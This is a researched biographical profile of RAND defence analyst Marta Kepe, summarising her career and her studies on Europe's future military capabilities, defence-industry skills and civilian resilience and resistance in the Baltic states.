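# Marta Kepe: career and research of a RAND defence analyst

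## Who is Marta Kepe, and what posts has she held?

Marta Kepe is a senior defence analyst at RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation. She comes from Latvia, and much of her research concerns what soldiers and civilians would each have to do if their country came under attack. She has written on the future needs of European armed forces, on how Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania prepare for invasion and occupation, and more recently on whether Taiwan's civilians could get through a war with China. The latest dated source for her job title is *Marta Kepe*, a profile updated on 18 March 2025 by the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), an Estonian think tank. She was still at RAND that autumn, when she called herself "a resilience analyst" in the RAND podcast episode *Is Taiwan Prepared for an Attack by China?* (30 September 2025).

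RAND does research for governments and other clients and publishes much of it. According to her Georgetown University faculty profile, *Marta Kepe*, her work at RAND supports the US Department of Defense. She does part of this work through the National Defense Research Institute, a US government-funded centre at RAND that serves the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the Navy, the Marine Corps and other defence bodies. *Civilian-Based Resistance in the Baltic States* (Binnendijk and Kepe, 2021) is a typical study. An office at US European Command in Stuttgart commissioned it, the two researchers finished in August 2020, and the sponsor and a Pentagon review office checked the text for security before RAND released it. RAND includes a standing notice that its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors.

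### Education and early posts

Kepe holds a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service in Washington. None of seven published profiles gives the year of that degree or mentions an undergraduate degree. She speaks English, Latvian, French and Russian, according to the Atlantic Council's profile, *Marta Kepe*.

On the RAND podcast, Kepe recalled that as a child she lived through three events of Latvia's return to independence: the Baltic Way, a human chain across the three Baltic states in 1989; the Singing Revolution, the peaceful mass movement of those years; and the barricades that civilians put up in 1991. She called them a personal and professional inspiration. In all three, unarmed civilians acted against a much stronger power, a subject close to her later research.

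At the Latvian Ministry of Defence, she worked on regional military cooperation and on helping other states reform their defence sectors, according to *Marta Kepe*, KCIS's speaker biography for the 2023 Kingston Conference on International Security. She also worked for the NATO Advisory Team in Kosovo, a group of advisers that the alliance provided to Kosovo's security institutions. None of the profiles includes her job title there.

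On the podcast, she described a lesson from her defence reform work, though she did not tie it to either post. She said that governments building a new institution often get plenty of advice, but much of it conflicts on how to set the institution up, how to fund it and who should do what. These contradictions can stop the reform altogether. She made this point when explaining what the United States could usefully do for Taiwan, so this early experience evidently still shapes her recommendations.

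Only the Atlantic Council lists the National War College among Kepe's earlier workplaces, and it does not specify what she did there. The college is a US military institution in Washington that teaches strategy to senior officers and officials.

### RAND Europe and RAND

RAND has seven research divisions in the United States and two abroad, RAND Australia and RAND Europe. RAND Europe's work extends well beyond defence. In late 2026 it was reporting projects on how mental health services should protect people from radicalisation and on the support needs of British veterans.

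Kepe worked on the defence side, where KCIS lists three subjects: the capabilities Europe would need in future, the state of military and civilian technology, and how countries can cooperate on equipment from research and development through purchase to maintenance. A military capability is the ability to carry out a military task, including the people, equipment, training and support it needs. The Atlantic Council adds that she led projects in this area. According to her Small Wars Journal author biography, her work supported the development of Europe's defence industry and decisions on joint procurement. During this period she co-wrote an article for the magazine *European Defence Matters* on the revision of the Capability Development Plan, the European Defence Agency's periodically updated statement of what its member states' forces will need. HCSS, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies,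 credits the article to Kepe, Alex Hall and James Black of RAND Europe and its own Frank Bekkers.

No profile gives the date of her move from RAND Europe to RAND in the United States. An early byline, in The National Interest's *How to Deter NATO's Greatest Fear*, describes her as "an analyst" at the RAND Corporation, alongside a senior engineer, Jan Osburg, and a senior political scientist, Stephen Flanagan. The article probably dates from the second half of 2016, since it refers to that year's NATO summit in Warsaw as "in July". But RAND Europe belongs to RAND, so the byline does not show whether she was working in Europe or the United States.

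The start of her Baltic research is easier to date. In June 2016 two offices of the US Secretary of Defense asked RAND to assess unconventional ways of defending the Baltic states. Kepe wrote the resulting 2019 report, *Deterring Russian Aggression in the Baltic States Through Resilience and Resistance*, with Flanagan, Osburg and two others. *Total Defense*, a shorter article by Kepe and Osburg, appeared in September 2017. In September 2025 Kepe said she had begun to study where civilian and military capabilities meet "about eight or nine years ago", which gives 2016 or 2017 and roughly matches the other dates. She rose from analyst to senior defence analyst some time between the National Interest article and the 2023 conference.

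### Fellowships, teaching and an award

Kepe is a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank on international affairs. "Nonresident" means that she contributes to its work while holding her main job elsewhere. She belongs to the Transatlantic Security Initiative in the council's Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. In March 2025, ICDS also listed her as a member of the task group for the council's Adrienne Arsht National Security Resilience Initiative.

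She teaches part-time at Georgetown University, in the programme that awards the degree she holds. Georgetown's staff list, *M.A. in Security Studies Adjunct Faculty*, gives her rank as adjunct assistant professor, which other organisations shorten to "adjunct professor". Georgetown describes these adjuncts as experienced practitioners. Scott Harold, who wrote the Taiwan report with her, has also taught there.

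Kepe also teaches Baltic security at the Foreign Service Institute, the US State Department's school for diplomats, where she leads the courses on the Nordic and Baltic region. The only source for this is her Georgetown profile, whose wording seems to date from about 2023, so the post may have changed since.

In 2023 she was an Irregular Warfare Fellow at the Irregular Warfare Initiative, which her profiles describe as part of the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. The fellowship has ended, as Global Taiwan Institute's *Marta Kepe*, a later biography from a Washington think tank, refers to it in the past tense. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Marta Kepe* gives the broadest list of her interests, from national resistance and unconventional warfare to military logistics and the Russian military, and describes work on the United States, Europe, Russia, the Arctic and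 Africa.

In 2022, RAND gave its Innovation Spotlight Award to her report on Baltic resilience preparations. KCIS, the only source for the award, does not give the report's title. The most likely candidate is her 2021 study with Anika Binnendijk, judging by its date and its long chapter on current preparations in the three Baltic countries.

The profiles differ a good deal in which earlier posts they list, so any one of them gives an incomplete account of Kepe's career.

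| Profile | Date | Earlier posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| KCIS | 2023 | RAND Europe, Latvian ministry, Kosovo |
| Georgetown University | Undated; 2023 fellowship in the present tense | RAND Europe, Latvian ministry, Kosovo |
| ICDS | 18 March 2025 | RAND Europe, Latvian ministry, Kosovo |
| Global Taiwan Institute | Undated; 2023 fellowship in the past tense | Latvian ministry, Kosovo |
| Atlantic Council | Undated | RAND Europe, Latvian ministry, National War College, Kosovo |
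| Irregular Warfare Initiative | Undated | RAND Europe, Latvian ministry |
| Small Wars Journal | Undated | RAND Europe |

None of the seven gives a year for any of the earlier posts or establishes their order. Several list RAND Europe first, followed by the Latvian ministry and Kosovo, which could mean that they are in reverse chronological order or that they start with the post most like her present one.

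### The fields she works in

ICDS describes her focus as irregular warfare, civilian-based resilience and resistance, and military capability analysis. Some of these terms overlap, and Kepe and her co-authors have defined several of them.

Total defence, which many governments now call comprehensive defence, is a national security approach in which the armed forces, civilian government, businesses and the population all have planned roles. Flanagan and colleagues use the two names interchangeably, and include military defence, internal security, psychological defence, countering hostile information campaigns, keeping critical services running, civil preparedness and support for arriving allied forces. Kepe and Osburg explain that the idea particularly appeals to the Baltic states because they have few people, limited money and little territory to fall back across, so they want civilians who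 can protect themselves and assist the professional forces. In the National Interest article, Osburg, Flanagan and Kepe write that the approach aims to make society harder to destabilise before an attack and, if an invasion comes anyway, to make the country "indigestible" to the occupier.

Civilian resilience is a society's ability to prepare for, withstand and recover from an attack or other severe shock. For the Taiwan study, Kepe and Harold used a narrower definition that covers only anticipating an act of war, preparing for it, limiting the damage, surviving, and rebuilding when the fighting ends. Kepe used Ukraine to show why resilience matters for defence. Even in wartime, people have to get to work, children go to school, and everyone needs electricity, internet and roads. She also argued that a population that suffers less is harder to coerce. Harold said the study examined whether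 Taiwan's society could survive an assault, not whether civilians could take part in armed resistance.

Civilian-based resistance is organised action by civilians to deny an occupying power control and political gain. Binnendijk and Kepe take their definition of resistance from US Special Operations Command Europe, which describes it as an organised effort by a whole society to restore independence on territory that a foreign power has occupied. Under this definition, resistance succeeds only if the occupier leaves and the national government regains control. They distinguish resistance from insurgency, which uses subversion and violence to seize or challenge political control of a region.

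Many scholars use "civil resistance" to mean only unarmed methods, so one choice in Binnendijk and Kepe's definition is open to dispute. They study what civilians can do outside the armed forces, but they assume this would happen alongside an armed campaign to drive the occupier out, over months or perhaps a year, while allied troops prepare to intervene. They acknowledge the objection, quoting a theorist who warned in 1972 that adding civil resistance to military defence "could raise serious problems", because the two work in such different ways. They respond by looking for the risks of the combination and ways to reduce them. Their assumption seems realistic for a NATO member, since nobody expects the Baltic armies to stand aside, but it makes the historical record of purely unarmed movements a weaker guide.

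Grey zone activity is hostile state activity short of open war, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the use of proxies. Flanagan and colleagues use a related term, hybrid warfare, for a mix of information operations and open or covert pressure, sometimes including limited force, that stays just short of provoking a military response. Uncertainty about who is acting and why is often part of the method. Their main Baltic example is from 2007, when Estonia's decision to move a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn was followed by riots in the city, a siege of the Estonian embassy in Moscow, economic penalties and waves of cyberattacks on government and bank websites.

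Irregular warfare is the broadest of these terms and means a struggle for influence or control waged largely by means other than battles between regular armies. Flanagan and colleagues use the narrower term "unconventional warfare" for violent and nonviolent action outside traditional military activity that helps to deter an attack, supports the regular forces or counters an occupation. It includes sabotage, subversion and informal intelligence gathering, whether by soldiers or civilians. The 2019 report covered this whole range for the Baltic states, and Binnendijk and Kepe's 2021 study examined the civilian part.

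## What has Kepe written on Europe's future military capabilities and technology?

Kepe's main work on Europe's future armed forces is *Exploring Europe's capability requirements for 2035 and beyond*, a 44-page study she wrote with James Black, Jack Melling and Jess Plumridge. The European Defence Agency published it in June 2018. Kepe, Black and colleagues (2018) tried to work out what European forces would have to be able to do from the mid-2030s and which technologies might help. The agency had commissioned RAND Europe, with support from HCSS, to revise the long-term part of its Capability Development Plan (CDP), and the study summarises the results for the public. The forecast predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine by nearly four years.

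### The Capability Development Plan

The agency is an EU body that helps its member states develop military capabilities together. It has drawn up the CDP with them since 2008, but the plan is only a guide. Governments run their own defence planning, and most also take part in NATO's separate planning process. In 2018, 22 of the agency's 27 members belonged to NATO.

Work on the plan covers three time spans. For the short term, planners identify where European forces fall short of the EU's agreed military goals and collect lessons from recent operations. For the medium term, they list what governments are developing or plan to develop, and look for projects that several countries could share. The long-term strand, which RAND Europe revised, covers needs from 2035 onwards, the technologies likely to matter by then and the condition of European industry. All three strands inform a single agreed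 list of EU priorities.

Planners look this far ahead because advanced equipment can take decades to design, build and bring into service, and may be obsolete when it arrives. Decisions made in 2018 would therefore shape the forces of the 2030s. Kepe had already helped make this case while the revision was under way, in *A Constant Eye on the Future*, a three-page magazine article by Hall, Black and colleagues (2017) that contrasted slow procurement with threats that can emerge with little warning.

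### From trends to requirements

The team first looked for new technologies and for social and strategic changes that could affect what armed forces need. It also developed scenarios for future conflicts and operations. In June 2017, at the agency in Brussels, it held a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion of a scenario to test plans or identify needs. Military planners and research experts from the member states took part, along with representatives of the agency, the EU Military Committee, the European Commission and NATO. The assessment covered six basic military tasks: command, inform, engage, protect, deploy and sustain. Finally, the team examined whether European researchers and manufacturers could meet the needs that participants had identified.

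The public study leaves out the more sensitive material. Its reference list includes three longer reports to the agency, on the exercise, on research and industry, and on the long-term requirements. Kepe is the first-named author of all three.

Many of the trends in the study concern society more than weapons. Kepe and colleagues expected older populations, less trust in government, competition for food, water and energy, and more fighting in cities. They thought states would use proxies more and that the line between war and peace would become harder to draw. They also expected armed forces to do more to support the resilience of civilian society, a subject Kepe was already studying in the Baltic states.

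From the exercise, they drew seven requirements that apply across all six military tasks.

| Requirement | What forces would need | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Quick exchange of data with allies and civilian organisations | Common standards for military and commercial satellite links |
| Decision-making | A current picture of events at every level of command | AI analysis of surveillance data |
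| Civil-military cooperation | Joint work with aid groups, companies and local authorities | Regular exercises with civilian organisations |
| Mobility | Fast deployment, with little or no local support | Light, modular equipment |
| Cyberspace | Defence and attack, as part of wider operations | Automatic detection of intrusions |
| Non-lethal capabilities | Ways to disrupt an enemy with less harm to bystanders | Better methods of judging the effect of non-lethal strikes |
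| Enhanced soldiers | Greater strength, endurance and resistance to disease and toxins | Protection against chemical and biological threats |

Kepe and colleagues linked the possible need for enhanced soldiers to Europe's shrinking and ageing population. They expected Europe to be the only region of the world with continuous population decline, and projected that the share of Europeans aged 60 or older would rise from 24 per cent in 2015 to 34 per cent by 2050. A smaller population means fewer potential recruits, so armies may have to keep soldiers in service for longer or send them on more intensive deployments. Each soldier would then need more strength and endurance. Exoskeletons, which are frames worn on the body, could help by making combat and supply troops stronger, better protected and more mobile.

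Each step of this argument is plausible, but a country short of recruits has options other than exoskeletons. It could extend conscription or enlarge its reserves, and Kepe and colleagues expected more women to serve in front-line combat. They did not compare exoskeletons with these alternatives. They also had other reasons for wanting hardier soldiers, including the spread of disease and the chance that hostile groups would acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

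### AI, autonomous systems and the other technologies

The study covers twelve groups of technologies: human enhancement; sensors; AI; virtual and augmented reality; smart materials; satellites and high-flying aircraft that can do similar jobs; autonomous systems; communications; 3D printing and other advanced manufacturing; nanotechnology; directed-energy weapons and electronic warfare; and energy generation and storage. Kepe and her colleagues thought many of the most original uses would come from combining two or more of these.

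They saw AI mainly as a way to help commanders and their staffs. Sensors on soldiers, vehicles, aircraft and satellites would produce large amounts of data, which AI could sort quickly enough for a commander to act on. They also suggested using AI to predict threats, plan supplies, manage airspace, support public communication and study the lessons of past operations. None of their examples under this heading involves a machine selecting or attacking a target.

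Autonomous systems would play a more direct part in fighting. Kepe and colleagues described swarms of uncrewed aircraft, vehicles or vessels that could overwhelm an enemy's defences, sometimes alongside crewed ones. They did not specify how much control people would keep over the swarms. Their other examples were uncrewed supply vehicles, which would reduce the need to protect convoys, and remotely operated or autonomous medical systems that could treat the wounded or evacuate them under fire.

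Human-machine interfaces, which let people instruct machines and receive information from them, appear as a product of combining augmented reality, AI and autonomous systems rather than as one of the twelve groups. For instance, a soldier might direct uncrewed vehicles by voice or gesture without steering each one.

The same technologies would be available to Europe's opponents. Kepe and colleagues warned that armed groups could use commercial parts to build fleets of cheap, disposable drones. To defend against swarms, they suggested directed-energy weapons such as lasers, which do not run out of ammunition as guns and missile launchers do. They also suggested hacking into an enemy's uncrewed vehicles and taking control of them. The drone forecast has proved largely accurate, although national armies have used cheap drones at least as much as armed groups have, above all in Ukraine.

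This study contains most of what Kepe has published on AI and autonomy outside her Baltic and Taiwan research. She does not appear to have written a separate work on AI, drones or autonomy, or commented publicly on them, between 2022 and 2026. Her Global Taiwan Institute biography lists none of the three among her subjects. This is too little evidence to call her a specialist in military AI, especially as the 2018 passages have four authors and draw on the views of the exercise's participants.

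### Limits of the forecast

Kepe and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was narrow. The seven requirements came only from the Brussels exercise, and the team did not check them against other sources. The participants knew European defence planning well, but most worked for governments or organisations that would use the results, so they may have favoured needs that their institutions already recognised.

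The review of research and industry also covered only technologies that came up in the exercise, not everything the team had found in its first scan. The team then left out cyber technologies, conventional weapons, crewed vehicles, pharmaceuticals, propulsion and radar, all important fields, because the agency was already studying them elsewhere. The list of twelve is therefore a poor guide to what Europe should buy first. Kepe and colleagues concluded that the need for conventional weapons would persist.

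The study also set aside ethical and legal questions, assuming that governments would stay within the law and ethical standards of the time. This omission matters most for autonomous weapons and changes to soldiers' bodies, where the main dispute is over what the rules should be. Elsewhere, the study described the application of international law to AI, autonomous systems and human enhancement as unsettled. Its discussion of industry listed the lack of agreed ethical norms among the barriers to developing these technologies.

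Kepe and colleagues also warned that steady technological progress could mislead the public and decision-makers into thinking that technology can solve every problem, which could lead to "overreliance" on it. New systems create new weak points, especially in cybersecurity, and would probably not remove the confusion of war, so the team recommended keeping simple means of communication as a fallback. They also wanted planners to prepare for wars in which Europe had no technological advantage, by investing more in training, larger forces and the ability to work with allies.

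The agency later published a successor, *Enhancing EU Military Capabilities Beyond 2040*. According to Agence Europe's *EDA publishes its analysis of future capacity requirements*, the report came out on 23 October 2023, and its main trends include connecting forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace; understanding events faster and more fully than the enemy; and being able to counter future weapons. The first two continue the requirements on information sharing and decision-making from 2018, but countering new weapons was not among that year's seven requirements. Shephard Media's *European Defence Agency report predicts multi-domain operations, new tech and robots* (2023) reported that the agency would use the trends to inform part of the EU priorities it was due to present to defence ministers that November.

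### Industry, joint procurement and skills

Kepe and colleagues identified obstacles that could prevent European companies from making future military equipment. Armed forces once led innovation, producing inventions such as satellite navigation and the internet that civilians later used. By 2018, the researchers wrote, new technology increasingly came from commercial companies, many of them outside Europe. The European Defence Agency's 27 members together spent about €8.8 billion on defence research and development, while Amazon alone spent €14.2 billion on research. European defence manufacturers also relied entirely on imports for 19 of the 39 raw materials they most needed. Other obstacles included scattered research programmes, missing technical standards, high costs for new firms and a shortage of engineers and computer specialists.

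Countries can get more from limited budgets by buying and maintaining equipment together. Kepe was first author, with Muravska and colleagues, of a 2019 report on this for the same agency, *Opportunities for European collaboration in armoured vehicles*. RAND Europe's project summary, *Opportunities for collaborative armoured vehicle investment*, says the team reviewed existing research, designed a cost model, surveyed officials and others involved, and held a workshop. The project covered tracked, wheeled and protected transport vehicles. European countries owned a wide mix of models, but many had vehicles from the same families, which gave them a basis for working together.

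The team identified five forms of cooperation:

- a shared stock of spare parts;
- a joint facility for complete overhauls;
- a common upgrade for vehicles that several countries already own;
- a single order for an existing vehicle, with few or no national changes;
- the joint design and production of a new vehicle.

Larger orders and shared investment could reduce each country's costs, and armies with the same vehicles can work together more easily. But governments want different specifications, follow different timetables and laws, and have their own industries to protect. They would also have to accept some dependence on one another. A country that relies on a foreign depot for overhauls, for example, needs to be confident that the depot will still serve it in a crisis. RAND Europe therefore included a shared view of threats among the conditions for success, along with similar fleets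 and matching procurement plans. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's biography of Kepe mentions work on "models for multilateral through-lifecycle capability management", which fits this kind of project.

Kepe also worked on the shortage of skilled people. She is named fourth on *Vision on Defence-Related Skills for Europe Today and Tomorrow* (Galai, Retter et al., 2019), a report for the European Commission, and co-wrote its methods annex with four others. The main report has at least ten authors, so it is impossible to tell which findings are hers.

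RAND Europe's *Building the evidence base on skills in the European defence industry* drew on 371 training and skills initiatives in 16 EU countries, 17 EU policies and funding tools, 51 interviews and 81 survey responses from industry. The researchers then tested their findings in another 39 interviews and nine workshops. The survey was small for an industry spread across the EU, so the agreement between these sources is stronger evidence than any one of them.

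The researchers found gaps in four areas: general technical skills; skills specific to one field, such as naval engineering; skills in new technologies, including AI, robotics and cybersecurity; and supporting skills, such as management and procurement. Some causes were common to many industries. Experienced staff were retiring, courses did not match employers' needs, and civilian companies competed for the same graduates, some of whom saw defence work as dull and badly paid.

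Other causes were particular to defence. A government is often a defence company's only customer, so when it stops ordering new equipment, the company has little reason to keep or train specialists. Specialists mostly learn their skills by working on one programme for years, so those skills are hard to rebuild after a long gap in orders. Kepe and colleagues had raised the same problem with directed-energy weapons in the 2018 study, warning that engineers would have nowhere to learn how to make them without a programme to work on. RAND Europe blamed two decades of low investment for much of the stagnation in skills, but noted that national defence funding had recently begun to rise. More money would ease the shortage of orders, but new engineers would still need years on a programme before they could replace those who had retired.

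## What does Kepe's research say about civilian defence in the Baltic states?

Kepe's Baltic research starts from a military imbalance. In 2017, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had about 22,000 troops between them and no tanks or warplanes, while Russia had roughly 300,000 troops in its western military district alone. Kepe and Osburg saw no way for the three countries to close that gap. They also expected cost and politics to keep NATO from stationing enough troops in the region to stop a full invasion. In three works published between 2017 and 2021, Kepe and her colleagues examined how far civilians could make up for these military shortfalls.

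### Citizens in national defence

The 2017 article is based on the theory that an invader weighs expected gains against expected losses, so a country that cannot win a battle can still try to deter an invasion by reducing the gains and increasing the losses. Kepe and Osburg added that resistance would show allied governments that the population did not accept its new rulers.

The three countries had taken different approaches. Estonia's already included government, business and civil organisations. Lithuania had followed a total defence policy since the early 1990s, inspired by the Nordic countries and Switzerland, and expected every citizen to resist in any way that international law allows. Latvia was only starting, with no conscription and voluntary national defence courses in just 13 schools.

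Kepe and Osburg emphasise exercises and training. Estonia's 2015 exercise, Siil ("Hedgehog"), brought together 13,000 reservists, volunteers, conscripts, professional soldiers and allied troops. Since 1999 Estonia had also run a national defence course for politicians, officers, local officials, business people and members of voluntary groups. Part of the course's value is that participants get to know one another before a crisis.

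Kepe and Osburg estimated that more than 2.5 million people in the Baltic states were ready to take up arms, over a hundred times the number of serving troops. They took the share of poll respondents who were willing to help defend their country (56 per cent in Estonia, 39 per cent in Lithuania and 33 per cent in Latvia) and applied it to the whole population. The estimate is the article's most striking figure but also its weakest, because they included children and the very old and treated any willingness to help as willingness to fight. Elsewhere they were more cautious, noting that few people in the region joined civic groups, that Russian speakers often followed different media from their neighbours, and that many people felt cut off from political decisions.

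### Would these preparations deter Russia?

In a 2019 study of civilian defence in the Baltic states, Flanagan and colleagues reviewed national strategies and the experience of Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. They also spoke to more than 100 officials, commanders and other experts in the Baltic states, Finland and Sweden. Earlier RAND wargames had suggested that 22 to 27 Russian battalion groups could cut off Riga and Tallinn within 30 to 60 hours.

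The team divided a possible conflict into six phases, with different work for civilians in each.

| Phase | Main task | Example of a civilian role |
|---|---|---|
| Before a conflict | Deter an attack | Churches and civic leaders condemn Russian interference |
| Covert attack | Keep control of territory and key sites | Residents gather around key sites and publish video |
| Invasion | Delay the advance | Lorry drivers block a bridge |
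| Occupation | Deny the occupier control | Local groups publicise what Russian troops do |
| Allied counterattack | Help the liberating forces | Volunteers shelter people displaced by fighting |
| Peace | Restore order and services | Neighbours help displaced minority families settle |

For these phases the team wrote seven scenarios, two of them about occupation because that phase mattered most to the sponsor. Each scenario has four versions, one for each type of group: heavily armed squads, lightly armed squads, cells that provide fighters with supplies and information, and cells that use only nonviolent methods. The team then judged what equipment each group would need. Communications, night vision, computers, cameras, off-road transport and small arms ranked highest. Small drones were also listed but ranked lower, though that would probably change after their mass use in Ukraine.

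Flanagan and colleagues found that Estonia had the most developed plans. Its Defence League, a volunteer force under military command, had about 16,000 members and another 10,000 in women's and youth organisations. Lithuania had the largest regular forces, had brought back conscription in 2015, and had marked out public shelters. It had also published manuals on how citizens could resist, with or without weapons. Latvia had prioritised its professional army and halved the budget of its National Guard after the 2008 financial crisis, but planned to expand the guard from 8,000 to 12,000 by 2027. The team compared plans, numbers and organisation, and did not assess how well each force could do its job.

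The three countries also had different fears. Estonia and Latvia have long borders with Russia and large Russian-speaking minorities, whose grievances Moscow might exploit. Lithuania worried more about an attack from Belarus and Kaliningrad, the Russian territory to its west, that could close the narrow land route from Poland. Flanagan and colleagues doubted that Russian speakers would welcome an invasion, and wrote that over half of those in Estonia would personally help to defend the country. Their own chart shows a lower figure for October 2017, when 41 per cent of residents who were not ethnic Estonians said they certainly or probably would help, compared with 61 per cent of ethnic Estonians.

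The team estimated that equipping 1,000 groups across the three countries would cost about $125 million. The estimate covers the first purchase of equipment at commercial prices, but not training, maintenance or operations. The 100 heavily armed squads account for $51 million, at about $510,000 each, while a nonviolent cell would cost about $60,000. Spread over five years, this initial spending comes to around $8 million a year for each country, which looks affordable next to Estonia's 2018 defence budget of $636 million.

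Flanagan and colleagues thought US aid could cover some of the cost. They also recommended that the United States and other allies:

- support training in crisis management and civil defence;
- help to set up intelligence centres that combine police, military and civilian information, for earlier warning of an attack;
- give border guards better sensors, and expand training and equipment for special forces and national guards;
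- help to build up scattered stocks of food, clothing, medical supplies and other necessities;
- coordinate their answers to Russian information campaigns, for instance by funding independent Russian-language broadcasters.

Weapons given to civilians could end up on the black market, and members of an armed group could turn to crime or attack minorities. To reduce these risks, the team proposed vetting members carefully and restricting heavy weapons to a few squads controlled by special forces or volunteer defence units.

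In the 2019 report, Flanagan and colleagues thought these efforts would probably affect Russia's calculations, but said that a thorough assessment of their deterrent effect needed more analysis and wargaming. Other researchers, in a paper from the National Defense University, a US military institution, drew on wargames held between late 2017 and winter 2019 and found that the results pointed to the value of comprehensive defence for the Baltic states. Those results depend on what the players assumed about Moscow, though, so the case for deterrence remains a reasoned judgement.

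### What could civilians do under occupation?

Binnendijk and Kepe considered what would happen if deterrence failed. They drew five aims from earlier research on armed and unarmed resistance, which connect individual acts, such as a strike, to the end of an occupation. They tested these aims against Baltic history from 1940 to 1991, using historians' work. They then assessed current preparations from public documents, press reports and interviews, most of them conducted on a trip to the three countries in September 2019.

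- Imposing costs means making the occupation more expensive in money, troops or reputation, for example through strikes and boycotts. When France occupied Germany's Ruhr region in 1923, it had to call up reserves because it doubted that its soldiers would obey orders.
- Securing outside support can bring in money, diplomatic pressure, sanctions or troops. Binnendijk and Kepe cite research in which support from a foreign state tripled a violent campaign's chance of success.
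- Denying consolidation means keeping the lawful government going, in exile if necessary, and keeping institutions and industry out of the occupier's hands.
- Reducing the capacity for repression includes hiding or evacuating people at risk, and exposing violence so that it turns opinion against the occupier. Under Nazi occupation, Danes helped all but 472 of the country's roughly 8,000 Jews to escape.
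- Widening popular support is difficult because everyone benefits from liberation, including those who leave the risks to others. Campaigns therefore need safe and easy ways to take part.

The Baltic campaign against Soviet rule from 1955 to 1991 shows how these aims can support one another. For most of the period, civilians could not deny the Soviet Union political or economic control, but they protected their culture by keeping their languages in schools, practising their religion and preserving banned flags and songs. In the 1980s, heritage and environmental groups used this shared culture to build mass support. They collected almost 900,000 signatures against changes to the Soviet constitution, and about 300,000 people came to a song festival in Tallinn in 1988.

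With so many people involved, the movements could finally put political pressure on the Soviet government. They helped similar movements in other Soviet republics, and the Russian leader, Boris Yeltsin, took up their cause against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Repression also became harder. After Soviet forces killed 13 civilians in Lithuania in January 1991, half a million people rallied in Latvia. Yeltsin urged Soviet troops not to use force against unarmed crowds, and the US president, George H. W. Bush, warned Gorbachev that more violence would freeze relations. Until then, although the United States had never recognised the Soviet annexation, Western governments had given the Baltic movements little active help and had sometimes urged them to hold back.

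Binnendijk and Kepe rated how far resisters achieved each aim in this period and in the earlier, mostly armed one.

| Aim | 1940–1955, mostly armed | 1955–1991, mostly unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Imposing costs | Moderate | Low, then high |
| Securing outside support | Low | Moderate |
| Denying consolidation | Moderate | Low |
| Reducing the capacity for repression | Moderate | Low, then high |
| Widening popular support | Low | High |

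Some of these ratings are debatable. "Moderate" seems generous for repression in the first period, when Soviet forces tortured, deported and killed people with few consequences. The second period is also an uncertain guide to a future war, since the campaign took decades and succeeded against a state that was already breaking up.

They assessed preparations in 2020 and found large differences between the aims. Outside support was the strongest area, since the three countries belonged to NATO and the EU and had more than 100 embassies and large communities abroad. But only Lithuania had considered what its citizens abroad could do in a crisis, and all three focused more on allied governments than on the voters who might have to support a war.

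Armed forces and volunteer units would inflict most of the direct losses on an occupier. Lithuania had published advice for other civilians on refusing to cooperate, but Latvia and Estonia offered little guidance. Binnendijk and Kepe thought that cyber operations gave civilians the clearest way to contribute, at fairly low personal risk.

Plans to keep an invader from consolidating control were further along for maintaining government than for supplying food. Latvia's ambassador to the United Nations could take over representing the state, and Estonia's cabinet had met in Brussels in 2017, which showed it could work from abroad. Each country had oil reserves for at least 75 days. But Latvian ministries had reportedly received no money for the emergency food that the law required, and Estonia had only begun planning how to distribute supplies. Lithuania vetted foreign investors in critical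 infrastructure, while Estonia had no such process.

The three governments relied on crisis manuals, courses and exercises to protect people and win their support. Officials worried that too much information could cause panic. Although the three countries face the same threat, Binnendijk and Kepe found no substantial cooperation between them on resistance or resilience. They advised allies to help with civil defence, vital supplies and the contest over information, and to include Baltic civilians in military plans and exercises.

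### Could a ruthless occupier crush resistance?

Wasielewski (2021), in *Russian Rear Area Operations and the Resistance Operating Concept*, argued that Russia would answer resistance with terror. He was criticising a 2019 handbook from US Special Operations Command Europe, which Binnendijk and Kepe also drew on. In his scenario, Russia overruns all three countries and NATO needs several months to a year or more to return. Meanwhile, Russia could send up to half a million security personnel, on top of its regular troops, into a region of about 5.8 million people. They would cut communications, issue new identity papers, recruit informers, and punish whole villages for sabotage. Wasielewski pointed to Russian conduct in Chechnya and Syria, and warned that a nation of 1.5 million people could not survive losses on the scale of Afghanistan's.

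Baltic history supports this objection. The Forest Brothers, partisans who fought Soviet rule after the Second World War, tied down perhaps 60,000 to 70,000 Soviet soldiers and irregulars in Lithuania alone. The Soviet Union still defeated them by deporting the families who fed them, forcing farmers into collectives and planting agents in their ranks. Some partisans also lost support by threatening villagers to get their help.

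Kepe and her co-authors accept much of this. Osburg, Flanagan and Kepe wrote in The National Interest that resistance can delay an invader and rally support abroad, but that driving out an entrenched occupier takes outside help. Flanagan and colleagues acknowledged that preparing for armed resistance could increase civilian deaths. They thought it might still be worthwhile if it made an invasion less likely, provided that a NATO counterattack followed within weeks or months. Binnendijk and Kepe likewise regard allied military intervention as the most effective defence.

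To limit the harm, they also suggest that planners give civilians tasks with different levels of risk and clearly separate them from armed fighters. This separation is the weakest part of their answer, because international law protects civilians only if the occupier respects it, and someone who brings food or information to a fighter has already blurred the distinction. Exposing atrocities would also be much harder if Russia cut off phones and the internet, as Wasielewski expects.

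His own advice is closer to theirs than his criticism suggests. He wanted resisters to weigh every operation against the likely reprisals and, if necessary, to give up sabotage and guerrilla attacks. They could still gather intelligence, shelter people and document war crimes. The dispute is therefore about how much armed action a small nation can risk before NATO arrives, which depends largely on how soon that is.

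### Latvia's policy and the war in Ukraine

Latvia has changed its approach more than its neighbours have. It gave up total defence after joining NATO in 2004, announced a return to it in 2017 and began introducing a comprehensive defence system in 2019. Flanagan and colleagues described a plan that included military and civil defence, cooperation with business, public education and economic resilience. Legal changes obliged citizens to answer a general mobilisation and not to collaborate with illegal authorities. They also required the head of the armed forces to respond to an attack without waiting for orders. In 2020, however, Binnendijk and Kepe found that Latvia still had no action plan for economic resilience and had not settled who was responsible for what.

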